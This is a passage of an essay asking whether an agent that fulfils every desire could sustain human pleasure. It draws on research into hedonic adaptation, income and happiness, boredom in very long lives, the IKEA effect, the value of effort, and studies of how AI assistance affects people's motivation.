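The desires left over wouldn't do much to preserve pleasure on the relief view, because a want that nobody can meet never brings relief. Ada would feel the discomfort of an empty jar but never the pleasure of filling it. She would get more pleasure from ordinary wants that she can let arise and then meet, such as an appetite for dinner, as long as she kept enjoying her dinners.

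## Does enjoyment fade or run out?

Someone who loves a dish tonight may be tired of it by the weekend, and a family living by the sea may hardly notice the view after a year. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation. If adaptation were complete, an agent could fulfil people's every desire and leave them feeling much as they did before.

Enjoyment could also run out. After thousands of years, even a person who never got used to anything might have done everything she could enjoy. An agent that stopped people's pleasures from fading might still run out of pleasures to give them.

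The psychologists Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein pointed out that enjoyment can fade in more than one way. Suppose a man's salary doubles. His idea of a normal salary may shift upwards, so his pay no longer pleases him but a bonus still does. Or he may become desensitised and care less about both pay rises and bonuses. In the first case, an agent could please him by varying what it gave him, but in the second it would have to change how his mind responds. Repetition can also increase enjoyment, as when someone learns to taste the differences between wines.

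### Lottery winners

The most famous evidence for adaptation is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, a 1978 paper by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery, 22 people from the same areas who hadn't won, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and their neighbours rated theirs at 3.82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The winners also reported less pleasure than their neighbours in everyday things like eating breakfast or talking to a friend.

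The accident victims rated their happiness at 2.96, so the gap between them and the neighbours was almost five times the gap between the neighbours and the winners. People often misreport the study as showing that the victims were nearly as happy as everyone else.

The researchers interviewed each person only once, so they couldn't track whether anyone's happiness rose and then fell. They also had too few winners to rule out a large effect. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) convert the 1978 result to a gain of 0.014 standard deviations for every $100,000 won, with a standard error of 0.025. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers typically differ.) The average prize was $1.18 million. If the effect was proportional to the prize, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.4 standard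 deviations to a large gain of about 0.7.

Lindqvist and colleagues' own Swedish study is much better. They used 3,362 responses from a 2016 survey of lottery players, taken 5 to 22 years after the draws. They compared players who had the same chances but won different amounts, so only luck decided who got more. They published their analysis plan before seeing any answers, and their invitation letter didn't mention lotteries, in case winners felt they ought to sound happy.

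| What players reported | Effect of winning $100,000, in standard deviations | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Satisfaction with their finances | 0.067 | 0.012 |
| Satisfaction with life overall | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Happiness | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Mental health | 0.013 | 0.016 |

The gains in happiness and mental health are too small to distinguish from zero. The gain in life satisfaction is clearer but modest, at about 0.07 points on a 0-to-10 scale. That may be all we should expect, since $100,000 spread over twenty years is only about $6,000 a year.

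The gain in life satisfaction didn't fade. It was 0.058 among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, higher than in the whole group. So people don't adapt completely to getting richer, at least in how they judge their lives.

How winners feel from day to day is less clear. Nobody answered the survey within five years of winning, so an early burst of joy could have faded before then. Most of the gain in life satisfaction also seems to come from satisfaction with money, because it shrank by 73 per cent when Lindqvist and colleagues took financial satisfaction into account. A winner might feel much the same as before on most days, but rate his life more highly when surveyed because he thinks of his money.

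### Does happiness level off with income?

If meeting people's wants could bring them only so much pleasure, we might expect their happiness to stop rising once they could afford most of what they wanted. In 2010, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton found something like this in more than 450,000 responses to an American survey, where people's daily emotions improved with income only up to about $75,000 a year.

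Matthew Killingsworth, another happiness researcher, then found no such limit. *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021) used over a million responses to phone prompts about how people felt at that moment. Average happiness rose with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with the same increase in happiness. The increase was as steep above $80,000 as below it.

To settle the matter, Killingsworth, Kahneman and the psychologist Barbara Mellers (2023) worked together on *Income and emotional well-being*, which reanalysed the phone reports from 33,391 employed American adults. They found the plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent, whose happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then hardly at all. They suggest that money can't do much about the miseries that remain above that income, such as bereavement and depression. Among the happiest 30 per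 cent, happiness rose even faster above $100,000 than below it.

They also explained why Kahneman and Deaton had seen a plateau for everyone. The older survey used yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had smiled a lot the day before. Most people on high incomes gave nearly all the happy answers, so researchers could use the survey to identify miserable people but not to distinguish contented people from delighted ones.

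The dispute isn't quite over. The three of them looked for a bend at $100,000 only because the older survey had suggested it. *Income and emotional well-being* (Bennedsen, 2024) used the same data but chose the point where a bend fitted best, somewhere between $175,000 and $250,000. Above that point happiness was flat, even for the happiest people. But this plateau is based on only three income brackets and about 9 per cent of the sample, and Bennedsen thinks the question needs more research.

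Killingsworth's later paper, *Money and Happiness* (2024), compares 33,269 Americans on a wide range of incomes with two wealthy groups of 2,129 and 49 people. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, the wealthiest groups scored close to 6 out of 7 for life satisfaction, while people on low incomes scored just above 4. But the study didn't measure how the wealthy felt from moment to moment, so Bennedsen could still be right that feelings level off.

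Income makes only a small difference to daily feeling. Killingsworth and colleagues report that the typical person with a household income of $250,000 was only about five points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the typical person with $15,000, or a little over one point per doubling of income. Kahneman and Deaton found that a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as having a headache. An agent might therefore do more for people's pleasure by curing their headaches than by making them rich.

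Comparing rich people with poor people also can't show how much money raises happiness, because cheerful people may earn more. The Swedish lotteries avoid this problem, and their effect on happiness was only about a third of what a comparison of incomes would suggest. So money seems to buy a little lasting pleasure at best. But money is a poor substitute for an agent that fulfills every desire. It can't cure most chronic pain or make a shy man good at parties, and people might adapt less to changes like these.

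### Why people get used to good things

The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker explained adaptation in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007) by treating happiness as a tool that evolution gave us for comparing our options. In their model, happiness has upper and lower limits, and we can't notice very small changes in it.

Suppose a forager's happiness runs from 0 to 10, and she can't feel a difference of less than one point. If the scale covers every harvest from 0 to 1,000 berries, each point stands for 100 berries. A place that yields 540 berries and one that yields 560 score 5.4 and 5.6, so they feel the same to her and she may choose the worse one. If the scale covers only harvests from 500 to 600, the two places score 4 and 6, and she picks the better one.

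Now suppose she finds a valley where the harvest is usually between 800 and 900. To keep choosing well, she needs the scale to shift to that range. A harvest of 840 then scores 4, as 540 did before, so she eats far better but feels no happier. In Rayo and Becker's model, the best position for the scale depends on what a person could have expected, given her own past and how her neighbours are doing.

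This is a good explanation of why people adapt, but it doesn't imply that they always have to. The forager's scale has to move because she will eat badly if she can't tell good places from slightly better ones. If an agent supplied her food, she could keep the old scale and enjoy every meal at 10 without risking hunger. She could no longer tell a very good meal from a superb one, which she might mind, but that wouldn't threaten her life.

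In *The pursuit of happiness*, Rachit Dubey, Tom Griffiths and Peter Dayan (2022) tested a related idea on simulated agents that learned to find rewards in small artificial worlds. Some agents received only the reward the world offered. For others, the reward also depended on how an outcome compared with their expectations and with a standard they aspired to. The comparing agents were "less happy", in that their own reward signal was lower, but they learned faster and collected more of what the world offered. Comparing kept them exploring when they might have settled for something mediocre.

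The simulations support the claim that never being satisfied can be useful, although a low number in a simulation isn't a feeling of discontent. Agents that compared too much did badly, as did agents with too many similar options. Someone with a desire-fulfilling agent would have an enormous number of excellent options, so a habit that once helped people find food might keep them searching for slightly better meals.

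### When nothing comes as a surprise

Robb Rutledge and colleagues, in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (2014), measured how quickly the effect of good outcomes on happiness fades. Volunteers chose between guaranteed sums of money and gambles, and rated their happiness every few rounds. The researchers tested 26 people in the laboratory and 18,420 more through a phone game. Happiness depended on people's recent expectations and recent prediction errors (how much better or worse outcomes were than expected). The total they had won so far didn't explain it.

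If happiness consisted only of prediction errors, a perfectly reliable agent would reduce it to zero. Suppose dinner is worth 10 points every evening and the diner at first expects nothing. After each meal, she moves her expectation halfway towards 10.

| Evening | Worth of dinner | What she expected | Prediction error | One-fifth dinner, four-fifths error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
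| 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 8.75 | 1.25 | 3 |
| Much later | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

By the end, the dinner is as good as ever, but the prediction error is gone. The agent could make each dinner one point better than the last. Her expectations would then lag behind, and the error would settle at 2 points an evening, but only until she learned to expect the improvement too. Mixing wonderful dinners with poor ones at random wouldn't help either, because the disappointments would cancel out the pleasant surprises.

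Happiness can't be only prediction error, because then anyone with accurate expectations would average zero, whatever their circumstances. A man who has had toothache every day for a year expects it, but it still hurts. Rutledge's results don't support such a simple theory either, since guaranteed rewards and the expectation of good things also raised people's happiness. Looking forward to a reliable dinner may itself be pleasant.

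The last column of the table follows a more plausible mixture. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, wanted to know how an agent, human or artificial, could choose its own goals. An agent that simply sought the most reward would keep choosing the nearest goal it knew it could reach, like someone who solves a maze and then walks the same route for ever. Gershman's solution is to make a goal attractive according to how much pleasant surprise the agent can expect from it:

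expected prediction error = true value of pursuing the goal − value the agent already assigns to it

This is a sum of many small errors whose intermediate terms cancel, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model of hunger. Once the agent has learned exactly what a goal is worth, the difference is zero, and the agent moves on to something it can't yet do. The rule also makes self-deception pointless. An agent that could set its own rewards might decide that everything was wonderful, but the prediction error would disappear as soon as the agent expected this.

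With this rule alone, though, an agent wouldn't bother to reach a state it already knew to be good. Gershman therefore adds back some of the plain value, and suggests that people may differ in the proportions. His formula describes what an agent is motivated to pursue, and the agent need not feel anything. But if enjoyment works in a similar way, fulfilling every desire on schedule would reduce people's pleasure without ending it, just as the diner in the table goes from 10 points to 2 and stays there.

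### Raising the baseline

Some psychologists think each person has a set point, a level of happiness they tend to return to. In 1996, David Lykken and Auke Tellegen estimated from studies of twins that genes account for about half of the differences in people's happiness at any one time, and perhaps 80 per cent of the lasting differences.

These figures don't show that set points are fixed. Genes also account for most of the differences in height within a rich country, yet average height rose a lot when children began to eat better. Set points do seem to move. Frank Fujita and Ed Diener followed 3,608 Germans for 17 years, and about a quarter ended up noticeably more or less satisfied with their lives than when they started.

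Yudkowsky usually prefers changing people's surroundings to changing their minds. But if people drift back to a genetically set level of happiness whatever anyone does for them, he would have no qualms about deleting the set point. He is less sure about deleting adaptation itself, partly because that sounds close to tampering with boredom. One of his readers thought adaptation and boredom were quite different. A person who reads the same book every day gets bored, whereas a person who gets a new book every day and no longer feels any thrill has adapted.

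David Pearce proposes raising all of people's moods while keeping the differences between them. Suppose a woman's moods run from −5 on her worst days to +5 on her best. If the agent adds 10 to all of them, they will run from 5 to 15. She will still enjoy a good concert more than a dull one, so she will still have a reason to choose it, but even the dull one will be pleasant. Her moods will still distinguish better from worse as finely as before, so happiness will still serve the purpose Rayo and Becker thought it had. An evening that goes exactly as she predicted, which would have left her at 0 before, will leave her at 10.

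The proposal to raise every mood equally works only if a mood can be good in itself, rather than just better than usual. Some people are miserable for decades without ever coming to feel neutral, and others are cheerful nearly all the time, so mood doesn't seem to be purely relative. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare mutation, feels almost no pain or anxiety and describes herself as very happy. One case can't show that everyone could live like this, but it makes a permanently high baseline much more plausible.

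Cameron has also burned herself on the oven and noticed only when she smelled it, so removing bad feelings can lead to injury unless something else gives the warning. Another of Yudkowsky's readers wanted to keep a low baseline because it drove them to create things. Pearce can reply that creating something would still feel better than not creating it. Nobody has tested whether the hope of moving from 10 to 12 would motivate an artist as much as the hope of moving from −2 to 0.

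### Bored at 342

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that anybody who lived long enough would run out of things worth living for. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who takes an elixir of life and stays 42 for three hundred years. By then everything bores her, so she refuses another dose and dies.

Williams thought that what he called categorical desires keep people going. A man may want lunch only because he is going to be alive at lunchtime anyway, but wanting to finish a novel gives him a reason to stay alive. An agent that fulfilled his desires could quickly use up these reasons, so he would keep needing new ones.

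This led Williams to a dilemma. If Elina's character stays the same, eventually everything that could happen to her and mean something will have happened. If her character keeps changing so that new things appeal to her, it isn't clear that the later woman is still Elina, or that Elina now has any reason to look forward to that woman's life.

Williams's worry about changing would also apply to ordinary lives. A girl of ten can't see the appeal of most of what she will care about at fifty, but she still has good reason to want to grow up. It seems to matter that the changes come gradually and grow out of what she already cares about, unlike the passions that Peer's program gave him at random. Elina is also an unfair test, because she has to watch everyone she loves grow old and die. If an agent gave everybody the elixir, her friends would live as long as she does.

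John Martin Fischer, in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), denied that someone whose character stays constant must eventually become bored. Some pleasures do exhaust themselves. A woman who is afraid of heights might climb a mountain just to prove that she can, and then have no reason to climb it again. But other pleasures, such as good food, sex, music and prayer, are repeatable. Nobody could enjoy these without a break, but people who space them out don't seem to tire of them.

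Experience supports Fischer for the length of a human life. People tire of a food after eating a lot of it, but the appetite comes back, and many people still enjoy breakfast at eighty, after about 29,000 breakfasts. Nobody knows whether they would still enjoy it after a life a thousand times longer. Forgetting should help, since a film you barely remember can be fun again. An agent that gave people perfect memories might therefore reduce their enjoyment.

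In *Artificial Fun* (2016), Ziesche and Yampolskiy define fun in a way that covers both kinds of pleasure. They count a piece of information as fun for a mind if the mind can understand it and either hasn't understood it before or enjoys working through it. For example, people go back to the same painting in a different mood, and Euler found a new proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers about 2,000 years after Euclid's.

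Fun could run out even though there is no end of things to learn, because any particular mind might enjoy only a finite number of them. Ziesche and Yampolskiy say they can't prove either that fun is endless or that it is finite. A limit would be a bigger problem for fun than for pleasure. If fun needs something new to learn, a finite supply will eventually run out, but a person could go on enjoying a finite number of repeatable pleasures for ever.

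### Improving by 2 per cent a year

Yudkowsky calculated how fast minds would have to grow if people needed every year to be better than the last. He assumed that the fun or value in a life grows as the cube of the mind's size, so a mind twice as large can have eight times as much. If fun or value has to rise by 2 per cent a year, the mind needs to grow by only about 0.66 per cent a year, because 1.0066 cubed is about 1.02.

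At that rate, growing tenfold takes about 350 years. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even a mind that started as a single atom could grow tenfold at most 80 times, which would take 28,000 years. A human brain already has about 10²⁶ atoms, which leaves 54 increases, or roughly 19,000 years. The real limit would come even sooner, because nobody can gather atoms faster than light.

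Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them produces such a short life:

| Improvement each year | How value depends on the size of the mind | Years until 10⁸⁰ atoms run out |
|---|---|---:|
| 2 per cent | As the cube | 28,000 |
| 2 per cent | In proportion | 9,300 |
| 0.2 per cent | As the cube | 277,000 |
| A fixed amount, equal to 2 per cent of the first year's value | As the cube | about 5 × 10²⁴¹ |
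| None | In any way | No limit |

How soon the atoms run out depends mostly on the demand for percentage growth. They would last vastly longer if growth were by a fixed amount instead, while replacing the cube with simple proportion would only make them run out in a third of the time.

However, a fixed yearly gain in happiness can require far more matter. If minds worked like incomes, with each doubling adding the same small amount of happiness, a person who wanted that amount every year would have to double in size every year, and would use up 10⁸⁰ atoms in about 266 years. Only someone who doesn't need endless improvement would avoid running out of resources under every assumption.

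Yudkowsky chose a percentage because of Weber's law, which says that people notice a change in a stimulus only if it is large enough in proportion to the original stimulus. But the law would require endless growth only if people could enjoy nothing except noticeable improvements, and you can enjoy a bath that feels no better than yesterday's. A toothache can also hurt every day without getting worse, which is a reason to doubt that feelings depend on noticeable change. There is some evidence, though, that people like improvement for its own sake. Gershman cites experiments in which people preferred rising payments to falling ones, even when the rising payments added up to less.

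Yudkowsky also considered storing pleasure as a number, which would need very little memory. A standard 64-bit number could grow by 10 per cent a year for nearly 7,500 years before it needed a bigger format. He says he doesn't know what would turn such a number into a feeling. Writing a higher number on a thermometer doesn't warm the room, so we can't assume that writing a higher number in a brain would make anyone happier.

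One of his readers suggested an easier trick. If you turn a stereo down too slowly for anyone to notice, you can keep turning it up again in pleasant steps without ever making the music louder than it was at the start. A listener who wanted the music to really improve every year would object that the agent was fooling her, but one who only wanted to go on enjoying it might ask the agent to do this.

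## Does getting things without effort make them less enjoyable?

The listener whose stereo keeps getting louder in pleasant steps only has to ask for her pleasure. Some psychologists would expect her to enjoy the music less for that reason. If they are right, an agent that gives people what they want reduces their enjoyment even before they have had time to get used to what they receive.

Yudkowsky wanted people to have challenges because people learn from them. The claim that effort adds to enjoyment is broader, since it includes effort from which you learn nothing, such as assembling a bookcase. It is also easier to test in a laboratory.

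### A box you built yourself

Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA effect*, had 52 students either assemble a plain storage box or inspect a ready-made one. Each student then bid for their box. The researchers would draw a price at random and sell the box at that price to anyone who had bid at least as much, so nobody could gain by bidding more or less than the box was worth to them.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the builders rated their liking for the box at 3.81 and the others at 2.50. That is a difference of about one standard deviation, which is large for psychology. The builders also bid 63 per cent more, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Three further experiments had similar results:

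| What people made | People in the experiment | Makers' average bid | Average bid it was compared with |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A storage box | 52 | $0.78 | $0.48, from people given the box ready-made |
| An origami frog or crane | 106 | $0.23 | $0.05, from other people bidding on the same origami |
| A small Lego set | 118 | $0.84 | $0.42, from the same makers bidding on a partner's set |
| A storage box | 39 | $1.46 | $0.59, from people told to stop two steps before the end |

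The origami result is encouraging for anyone who lives with a very capable agent. Outsiders would pay 27 cents for origami folded by experts, and beginners valued their own attempts almost as highly. But different people bid on the experts' work, so the experiment doesn't show how you would feel about your own crane next to a perfect one.

Finishing a task seems to add more to how much people value the result than the work itself does. People who built a Lego set and then took it apart bid 43 cents for it and 29 cents for their partner's, a gap that could easily be due to chance, even though they had worked longer and handled the bricks more than people who stopped after building. The students who had to leave their box unfinished also valued it much less than those who finished, though this may be partly because an unfinished box is slightly worse to buy.

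Bids measure what people would pay rather than what they enjoy. Even the builders rated their liking for the box just below the middle of the scale, and the researchers didn't ask whether building it had been fun. Norton and colleagues mention research in which people rated their jobs among both their least pleasant and their most rewarding activities. An agent that took over such work might make people's days more pleasant while depriving them of something they valued.

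*The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth, 2017) replicated the basic effect in adults. *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect* (Marsh, Gil and Kanngiesser, 2022) tested 128 British and Indian children aged five and six, with a plan published in advance. The children divided ten coins between toys to show how much each was worth, before and after making a foam monster. They valued the monster they had made above an identical one, and the difference accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation that other factors left unexplained. Building it alone or with a classmate made no difference. Weak results in this field probably go unpublished more often than strong ones, so the true effect is likely smaller than the early experiments suggest.

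### Is effort itself pleasant?

People might value their boxes because they enjoyed the work, or because they were glad it was over. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) argues that effort is both a cost and a source of value. People and animals usually avoid effort, but people also run ultramarathons, even though there are easier ways to travel the same distance. The review claims that effort makes its products more valuable and is also valuable in itself, and that people can feel this value before, during and after the work.

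The strongest evidence that effort is unpleasant comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by the psychologists David, Vassena and Bijleveld. Simply Psychology's *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Association Between Mental Effort and Negative Affect* reports that the analysis covered 358 tasks and 4,670 people, and found that mental effort went with bad feelings across many kinds of tasks and populations. The association between effort and frustration was 0.85, where zero would mean no relationship.

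Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, reply that it is premature to conclude from this that effort is unpleasant by nature. One reason is that the figure comes from a standard workload questionnaire with one question about effort and one about frustration. Someone doing a hard crossword may be both frustrated and enjoying herself, but the questionnaire would record only the frustration. People also make more mistakes on difficult tasks, and they may dislike the mistakes rather than the effort.

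Bijleveld told Technology Networks that people may play chess despite the effort, because they have learned that it tends to bring rewards. They can then enjoy chess without enjoying the effort. This is possible, but the effort can't simply be something players put up with. If it were, they would look for weaker opponents, yet an easier game of chess is often a worse one.

*More Effort, Less Fatigue* notes that people repeatedly choosing between an easier and a harder task nearly always take the easier one. This seems to support Bijleveld, but *Interest and effort in learning and performance* argues that people avoid effort when it is unnecessary or wasted. In most of these experiments, the harder task gets them nothing they want. If an agent could fulfil every desire, all effort would be unnecessary in one sense, but people who wanted to do something themselves wouldn't be wasting theirs.

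People may also have to learn to like effort. *Training Willpower* explains psychologist Robert Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness, which holds that effort becomes attractive if hard tasks regularly bring bigger rewards than easy ones, because people come to associate the feeling of working hard with reward. *The pleasure of effort* describes early studies in which rats and children worked harder if they had previously earned rewards for a hard task instead of an easy one. In more recent experiments, people became more willing to take on effortful tasks after researchers rewarded them for cardiovascular signs of effort, regardless of how well they performed.

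Enjoyment of effort can certainly change while the effort stays the same. In a 2026 experiment with about 240 people, *Breaking Procrastination Down*, one group had a task split into small steps with rewards. They rated their enjoyment of the effort at 5.39 on average, compared with 4.67 in the control group, a gap of a little under half a standard deviation. Both groups thought they had worked equally hard. Why mental effort should feel costly at all is still unclear, according to Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*

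### Having nothing to do

Even if people don't enjoy effort, they might dislike idleness more. In *Idleness Aversion and the Need for Justifiable Busyness* (2010), Christopher Hsee, Adelle Yang and Liangyan Wang gave 98 students a 15-minute gap between two questionnaires. The students could hand in the first one nearby and wait, or spend the whole gap walking to a farther place and back. When both places gave out the same chocolate, 32 per cent walked, compared with 59 per cent when the chocolates were different.

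The walkers felt better afterwards than the people who waited, even when they had no choice about walking. Many students therefore chose the option that pleased them less, because they had no excuse to walk. This is a problem for an agent that grants every request, because if it offers to bring both chocolates to your chair, you will probably accept and lose your excuse for a walk. But walking is pleasant in ways that have little to do with being busy, so the experiment doesn't prove that any activity is better than none.

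In *Just Think* (2014), Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked people to sit alone with only their thoughts for 6 to 15 minutes. Many disliked it. In one of the 11 studies, people could give themselves an electric shock that they had earlier said they would pay to avoid. Twelve of the 18 men and six of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once in 15 minutes.

The study is famous for the shocks, but that result comes from only 42 people, and some of them may have shocked themselves out of curiosity. The finding that people would rather do something than think has much better support. Nicholas Buttrick and colleagues repeated that comparison in 2019 with 2,557 people in 11 countries, who also enjoyed ordinary solitary activities more than thinking. However, those activities included reading and watching television, which take very little effort. People seem to need something to occupy them,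 and an agent could supply that without making anybody work for it.

A quarter of an hour is also very short compared with a life without chores. In *Having Too Little or Too Much Time Is Linked to Lower Subjective Well-Being*, Marissa Sharif, Cassie Mogilner and Hal Hershfield (2021) looked at free time over whole days. Among 21,736 Americans in a time-use survey, wellbeing rose with free time up to about two hours a day, then levelled off, and fell after about five hours. The differences were small, and people with a lot of free time may be ill or out of work, which could itself make them unhappy.

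To get round this, Sharif and her colleagues asked people to imagine having 15 minutes, three and a half hours or seven hours of free time every day for at least six months. People expected to be happiest with three and a half hours. In a further experiment, those who imagined spending seven hours on things like hobbies and exercise expected to be about as happy as those with three and a half. These people were predicting how they would feel, as was the nurse who told her agent to take care of everything. Still, the results suggest that a lack of things they think are worth doing with their free time makes people unhappy, rather than the free time itself.

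### When an AI does the work

The experiments on boxes and chocolates compare ease with effort in artificial settings. AI assistants now reduce the effort of ordinary work on a large scale, and researchers have begun to measure how this feels to the people who use them.

In four studies by Wu and colleagues, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, more than 3,500 people did office tasks such as drafting emails and brainstorming ideas. Some of them used ChatGPT for the first task and then did the second without it (Fortune, 2025). The AI improved the first piece of work. But on the second, their intrinsic motivation, meaning their interest in the work for its own sake, was 11 per cent lower on average and their boredom was 20 per cent higher, according to the researchers' account in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*. Motivation and boredom stayed about the same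 among people who worked without AI throughout.

These percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying ratings. On a seven-point scale, an 11 per cent fall from 5 and a 20 per cent rise from 2.5 would each be about half a point, a noticeable but modest change.

The researchers think AI removes the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the most stimulating. They also found that people felt less in control while using it. Their sense of control returned when they worked alone again, but their enjoyment didn't, so a lack of control during the second task can't explain why they found it boring. A simpler explanation is contrast, since writing an email yourself may seem tedious when you have just watched a machine write one in seconds.

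If contrast explains the result, the risk lies in taking help away. A desire-fulfilling agent would do that only when people asked, though they might ask often. Someone who switched the agent off for a day to write a poem could find the first hour duller than if she had never had its help.

In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) measured how people felt about work done with AI. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone and then, on another day, a second one with ChatGPT 3.5, which was already an old model when the results came out. They randomly assigned the students to different ways of working with the AI. In one group, the AI produced the idea and outline, then drafted and edited the story, and the student could only approve or reject its output. In another, the student supplied the idea and outline, and the AI did the rest. A third group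 worked with the AI at every stage.

The students who could only approve were the least satisfied. They rated how well the process let them achieve what they wanted at 5.10 out of 7 when writing alone and 4.31 with the AI, a drop of about 0.4 standard deviations. In their essays afterwards, they expressed less pride in the story, and one felt "super removed from the content". But when Hosanagar and Ahn compared the change in satisfaction across groups, the differences were too small to rule out chance.

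The students who only supplied the idea and outline did far less of the writing than they had on the first day, but they were about as proud as those who worked on the story throughout. All three groups took about the same total time. So the dissatisfied students were probably unhappy more because they lacked a say in the story than because they hadn't worked hard.

There are two other possible explanations. Their stories were worse, and a better AI might have given them something to be pleased with. The rules also forbade them to offer any ideas of their own, so a student who thought of a good ending couldn't use it. An agent that fulfilled every desire would have let her write it.

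Other research finds that AI help can make people more motivated. In a 2026 study at one primary school, *Effects of Gen-AI integrated science reading activity*, children who read about science with an AI's guidance became more interested in reading for its own sake than children taught in the usual way. The researchers think the AI helped the children understand more and make more of their own choices. The children weren't randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites several reviews and experiments with university students that had similar results.

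These results needn't conflict with Wu's. The AI in the school helped children with reading they still had to do themselves to learn what a page said, whereas ChatGPT wrote the office workers' emails for them. An agent meant to help people enjoy themselves might do well to act more like the reading guide, at least with tasks people care about, since few people want to be guided through a chore such as a tax return.

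### Purpose and income

In *Life Matters*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) argues that people in a society where AI does most of the work could be satisfied with life but short of purpose. Life satisfaction tends to rise with income, but he cites Betsey Stevenson's comparison of countries showing that people's sense of meaning and purpose doesn't rise in the same way. Frey suggests that meaning comes from effort towards a chosen goal, such as raising a child or mastering a craft, and that comfort removes some of the need for effort.

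Frey's best example is the golfer Scottie Scheffler, who said that winning was "awesome for two minutes". Frey thinks the daily work of getting better gives a more lasting sense of meaning. He accepts that people can go on doing things that machines do better, as chess players have. But he thinks this works best for social or physical activities that amateurs have always done for pleasure, unlike back-office accounting, which few people are likely to take up as a hobby.

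Comparisons between countries are weak evidence that ease reduces purpose. Poorer countries also tend to be more religious and to have larger families, and either could give people a sense of purpose. Frey points out that losing a job harms people's mental health even if they lose no income. But he says jobs also provide structure, status and belonging, so the harm doesn't show that people miss the effort. Sweden, another of his examples, is very comfortable, but unusually many people there live alone, which may be why young Swedes find less meaning in life than older ones.

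Purpose is also different from enjoyment. Parents up with a newborn at four in the morning have plenty of purpose but very little fun. If Frey is right, an agent that removed all effort might make people feel that their lives were pointless, but they wouldn't necessarily feel less pleasure from day to day.

### Someone who never needed to try

Suppose a girl grows up with an agent that immediately does whatever she asks. Whether she enjoys things less than other people depends on why effort sometimes adds to enjoyment.

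If people simply enjoy effort, she has missed one kind of pleasure, but she can have it whenever she likes by taking up something difficult, and she enjoys her warm baths as much as anyone does. If Eisenberger is right, however, she may never have learned to enjoy effort, because hard tasks never brought her more reward than easy ones. She would then get no pleasure from the effort of climbing her first mountain. An agent could teach her to enjoy effort by making sure that her early efforts were rewarded, but it would have to start before she saw any point in trying.

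Effort may instead act as a sign of worth. In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills made some women go through an embarrassing initiation before joining a dull discussion group, and these women liked the group more than those who got in easily. They may have unconsciously reasoned that anything they had suffered for must be good. The girl would have no such reason to value anything she owned. But since she gets everything without effort, she can't use effort to tell better things from worse ones, and she might just judge by other signs, such as how things taste. This explanation therefore doesn't settle whether she would value her things any less.

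The evidence for this second explanation isn't strong. If effort were enough, people would have valued the Lego sets more highly after building and dismantling them, but they didn't. Norton and colleagues point out that Aronson and Mills couldn't test whether effort is enough without success, because every woman in their experiment succeeded in joining the group. In a 2018 study, Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood's *When and how does labour lead to love?*, children didn't value what they had made more highly when it took more effort.

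The third explanation is that effort makes people feel competent, because they set out to do something and managed it. This fits the Lego results much better, and it also fits the students who chose their own stories and let the AI draft them. If it's right, the girl would lack the feeling of having done things for herself, but she wouldn't need to do much to get it, since the Lego sets had only 10 to 12 pieces. The agent would have to choose tasks she could manage and let her finish them, because failing wouldn't help.

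Marsh and colleagues favour another possibility, that making something makes you feel that it is yours. If so, the girl might get much of the benefit by choosing things and helping to make them, even if she only does a little.

These explanations all concern things people make, achieve or earn, so they give no reason to think the smell of jasmine is less enjoyable when it takes no effort to get.

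No experiment has tested any of this on people whose every desire is fulfilled. Researchers can make one task easy for an hour, but their volunteers still have other unmet desires, such as money for rent or a call from a friend. Retired people and lottery winners have more of what they want, but not everything, and most of them spent years working first. A better test would give randomly chosen people a very capable agent for several years. They could tell it when to stand back, and researchers would ask them at random moments how they felt. But even these people would have learned to walk, read and tie their shoes by trying and failing, so they couldn't show us how the girl would feel.

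## Is pleasure the right thing to aim at?

Suppose researchers ran that experiment, and the volunteers lived with their agents for years, never tired of their pleasures, and said they felt wonderful whenever asked. We would know that an agent can keep people enjoying themselves, but not whether enjoyment was the right aim.

### The case for maximising pleasure

Nearly everyone agrees that pleasure is good for the person who feels it, but hedonists also have to show that nothing else is. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble argues that they should support this claim with the experience requirement, which holds that something can benefit or harm you only if it affects how your experiences feel. The requirement explains why it is hard to say what good it does you if an astronomer names a star after you and you never hear about it.

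The requirement doesn't entail hedonism. You could accept it and still think the experience of understanding a proof is good for you beyond any pleasure it gives you. A hedonist will ask what benefit would remain if the understanding never gave you any pleasure. Some people will answer that the understanding would still be worth having, and it isn't obvious how either side could persuade the other.

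Hedonism avoids several problems that desires create. Ada, Ben and Cleo can all be very happy, even though they can't all be the best violinist. It also implies that Kate gains nothing from the red tree unless she enjoys it.
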